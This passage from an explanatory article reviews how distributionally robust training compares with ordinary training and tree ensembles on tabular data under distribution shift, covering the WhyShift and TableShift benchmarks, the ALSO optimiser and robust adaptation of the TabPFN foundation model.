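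The datasets cover only economics and traffic, so results may differ in medicine. Liu and colleagues expect strong Y|X shifts to be rarer in image recognition, where a picture usually contains nearly everything a person needs to label it.

### Robust training against ordinary training

The DRO methods in the 2023 comparison were CVaR and chi-square DRO, versions of both with DORO's outlier filter, and group DRO. All trained a fully connected neural network. For each pair of populations, the researchers tried 200 configurations of each method and kept the one with the best accuracy on held-out data from the training population.

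Tree ensembles such as XGBoost were competitive in six of the seven settings. They lost about as much accuracy between populations as the other methods, so their lead probably came from fitting the training population better. DRO was competitive in three settings (moving house, taxi rides and the artificial age shift) and fell behind in the others. Rebalancing classes or groups did not clearly improve XGBoost.

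For the move from California to Puerto Rico, the researchers tuned the models on Californian data by average accuracy, by the gap between subgroups and by performance on the worst subgroup, and got similar results. Tuning by accuracy on Puerto Rican data substantially improved both DRO and the tree ensembles. However, a user who has such data can also train on it, so this doesn't test protection against an unseen change.

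The comparison favours trees in one respect, because it sets DRO on neural networks against ordinary training of a model class better suited to tabular data. Namkoong's *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts* reports an analysis of 10,000 DRO models that separates the effects of the model class, the type of set, the radius and how settings are chosen. The model class mattered most, with trees far ahead. The effect of the set was inconsistent between predicting income and insurance coverage, and DRO was also unreliable when the researchers judged each model by the state where it performed worst. The 2024 revision likewise concludes that model class and tuning affect performance more than the set or its radius.

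### An earlier benchmark with a different diagnosis

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) compared 19 methods on 15 classification tasks in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. They gave each method 100 tuning trials and chose its settings by accuracy on held-out data from the training population. A tuned tree ensemble lost between 1.3 points of accuracy, when predicting income in a new region, and 34.5 points, when predicting whether pupils at new schools would answer their next question correctly. They kept only tasks with a statistically significant loss, so TableShift can't be used to estimate how often models fail.

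No method consistently beat the tree ensembles on the new populations. CVaR, chi-square and group DRO, again on neural networks, had somewhat smaller accuracy gaps between old and new data, but mostly because they were less accurate on the old data. If a method lowers accuracy on the old data from 85% to 80% and leaves it at 75% on the new data, it halves the gap without improving accuracy for the new population.

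In 2022, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt compared more than 340,000 configurations on eight datasets and found that tree-based models do well on subgroups, even compared with methods designed for robustness or fairness.

The two benchmarks differ on the cause of the losses. In TableShift, the loss was larger when the share of each label had changed more, with a correlation of 0.71, and had no clear relation to Y|X shift. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a change in label shares can come from either kind of shift. The new strain raises the share of ill patients at the clinic from 33% to 39%, and the new town, with its original illness rates, raises it to 38%. WhyShift's split is more direct evidence because it compares the two populations on the same inputs, and TableShift describes its own analysis of causes as exploratory.

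They also found a correlation of 0.81 between accuracy on old and new data, stronger than most of the fits in WhyShift. This is probably partly because they pooled 15 tasks. A task that is easy in one population tends to be fairly easy in another, which produces a trend even if the ranking of methods within each task is unstable.

### Why the gains are small

Under a covariate shift, a flexible model with enough data already learns the best label for each input, so robust training can help only where data are scarce or the model is too simple.

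The increase in risk from a Y|X shift may or may not be avoidable. If the share of the clinic's middle group that is ill rises from 40% to 49%, the old rule is still the best one. Its risk rises from 21% to 23.7%, and no classifier using the same reading could avoid this. If the share rises to 60%, the old rule's risk rises by six points, which only a classifier that also flags the middle group could avoid.

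Reweighting sets don't usually produce this change, even when they contain the new population. The population with 60% ill patients in the middle group has a KL divergence of only 0.024 from the original, so it lies well inside the ball of radius 0.058 from the earlier example. The robust classifier for that ball still flags the same patients as the ordinary one, as expected from the theorem of Hu and colleagues. Its logistic risk is also higher once the strain arrives, at 0.523 compared with 0.489 for the ordinary classifier.

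The guarantee of 0.620 still holds, but the ordinary classifier did better on the shift that occurred because that shift wasn't the adversary's worst case. The adversary uses its budget on all three groups and makes every prediction less certain, whereas the strain affects only the middle group.

Namkoong reports the same mismatch in census data, where the worst-case distribution DRO built from Californian records did not match the real target states. The researchers also trained tree ensembles on the KL adversary's distribution for the insurance task. Performance improved in the worst of 50 target states but dropped a lot over all the states. A user who cares only about the worst state might accept this.

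### A better training algorithm

Some of the disappointing results could come from poor optimisation, since the worst-case weights are hard to learn at the same time as a neural network. Feoktistov and colleagues tested their algorithm ALSO, which updates the weights gradually, on 14 tabular datasets with 15 runs each. They chose datasets with a marked shift between training and test data, unbalanced classes or extreme target values. They compared ALSO with AdamW, a standard optimiser for ordinary training, and with four other DRO methods, using the same type of neural network and the same number of tuning trials for each.

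ALSO had the best average result on 11 of the 14 datasets, but on only three of the six classification datasets (the other eight are regression tasks). Its largest classification gain over AdamW was on a dataset of online shopping offers, where AUROC rose from 0.581 to 0.598 and another DRO method did equally well. The other five gains were between 0.001 and 0.005. The comparison has no tree ensemble, so it does not show whether ALSO would close the gap that WhyShift and TableShift found.

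The gains were clearer when the class proportions changed. Feoktistov and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two and removed images of one class from the training and validation data, until the other was up to 50 times as common. The test data stayed balanced. ALSO beat all its rivals, by a particularly large margin at ratios of 30 to 1 and above. The team acknowledges that DRO seems unnecessary without such differences within the data, and that grouping the data arbitrarily is unlikely to improve results.

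### Is the fault in the set or in the principle?

Namkoong argues that researchers choose ambiguity sets mainly for mathematical convenience and should model them on observed shifts instead. He does not conclude from these results that planning for the worst case is a mistake, and he considers DRO useful in practice when a short description captures the real change, such as a different mix of demographic groups.

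He describes two tests of this idea with linear classifiers. In the first, the population's age changed, and the adversary could alter only the features that differed most between age groups. In the second, a model for insurance coverage moved from Nebraska to Louisiana. The relationship between income and coverage had changed most, so the researchers built the set around it. In both tests, performance depended heavily on which variables the researchers allowed to change. The choice of set clearly matters, but the tests do not yet give users a reliable rule for choosing it. In the second test, finding the right variable also required labelled data from Louisiana.

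*DRO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library that makes it easier to try many ambiguity sets on many models. The library covers 14 kinds of robust problem and nine model classes, which combine into 79 methods.

The best support for Namkoong's reply comes from a study of tabular foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many datasets. TabPFN, the best known, was pretrained on synthetic datasets. It takes a user's labelled records as context and weights each one to predict the label of a new record. The probability of a label is the total weight of the context records with that label.

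Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, consider shifts in which only the proportions of groups change. For a fixed classifier, they prove that

change in risk ≤ (change in group proportions) × (highest group risk − lowest group risk)

where the first factor is the share of the population that moves from one group to another. Suppose a classifier has an error of 2% at one of a clinic's two sites and 18% at the other. If the harder site's share of patients rises from 50% to 80%, the error rises by 0.3 × 16 = 4.8 points. A classifier with the same error at both sites is not affected. This is why making the groups' risks more equal protects against a change in proportions.

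Their first method estimates the groups, so it needs no group labels. It clusters the training records of each class by their internal representations in TabPFN, then applies group DRO to the clusters. Training changes only 8,320 of the network's parameters (0.016%), which affect how much weight each context record gets.

The second method allows some change in how labels depend on inputs. It draws several subsets of the training data and uses TabPFN to predict labels from each one. The adversary may then mix these predictions in different proportions and move the inputs slightly.

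Kim and colleagues used five datasets on income, bank marketing, credit default, online shopping and taxi rides. They formed test groups by combining each label with a binary attribute. The table gives averages over the five datasets. The last column covers census income models trained in one of three states (Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan) and tested in another.

| Method | Mean group accuracy, five datasets | Worst-group accuracy, five datasets | Worst-group accuracy, new state |
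|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 72.1% | 44.7% | 62.6% |
| XGBoost | 72.9% | 46.0% | 64.3% |
| TabPFN | 73.8% | 47.9% | 64.2% |
| TabPFN with ordinary further training | 73.9% | 48.0% | 64.3% |
| GEORGE (an earlier method with estimated groups) | 72.7% | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| Their first method (estimated groups) | 79.3% | 72.6% | 68.3% |
| Their second method (mixed predictions) | 79.1% | 69.3% | 71.9% |

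Here the objective mattered more than the model class. When Kim and colleagues retrained the same 8,320 parameters with ERM, worst-group accuracy on the five datasets was 47.3%, compared with 72.6% with the robust objective. The first method also raised the average for four other foundation models by 15 to 22 points.

The test groups are defined partly by the label, so a model that misses most cases of a rare class has a low worst-group accuracy even if it does well on everything else. On credit default, XGBoost had a mean group accuracy of 64.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 30.7%, which suggests that it correctly classified nearly everyone who repaid but missed about two thirds of those who defaulted. Each estimated group contains only one label, so some of the gain probably comes from balancing the classes, which simpler methods can also do.

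The five datasets also test the kind of change that the ambiguity set contains. The transfers between states are a harder test, because the relationship between income and the other features may change too. Gains over TabPFN were smaller in these transfers, at about 4 and 8 points, and less consistent. For models transferred from Massachusetts to Michigan, XGBoost had a worst-group accuracy of 72.0%, compared with 66.4% and 70.5% for the two new methods.

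### Learning about the new population

Liu and colleagues suspect that Y|X shifts are common in tabular data because important features are missing. Suppose that, in some profession, 80% of people who are fluent in English and 30% of the others earn more than $50,000. If 90% of the profession is fluent in California but only 30% in Puerto Rico, then 75% earn that much in California and 45% in Puerto Rico. A classifier without fluency as a feature faces a Y|X shift that reverses the best prediction. If fluency is included, the same change is a covariate shift, and the best prediction for each person stays the same.

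Language seems to explain much of the real loss. The relationship between the recorded features and income differed most in occupations that mainly require communication, such as management and teaching. Adding a census question on English proficiency reduced the loss of accuracy between California and Puerto Rico from 10.3 points to 2.1. The question made no significant difference for models trained on California data and applied to South Dakota, so a feature that helps in one place may not help in another.

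They also tried adding a few labelled records from the new population. To choose useful ones, they fitted one model to each population and reweighted the records to the shared distribution. They then used a small decision tree to describe the region where the two models disagreed. Adding 250 Puerto Rican records from that region to 20,000 Californian ones improved accuracy more than adding 250 random Puerto Rican records. They present this as an illustration, not a rigorous test.

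For photographs, Namkoong similarly credits larger training sets rather than new algorithms with most of the progress on shifted data. The cost of collecting data then limits what a learner can do, so it helps to know which records to collect.

The online retailer whose churn model failed after its "buy one, get two free" promotion also recovered by using new data. Duan and colleagues report that the researchers still had access to customer records after deployment, so they could redesign the model and keep updating it. Many researchers lose that access once a model is in use.
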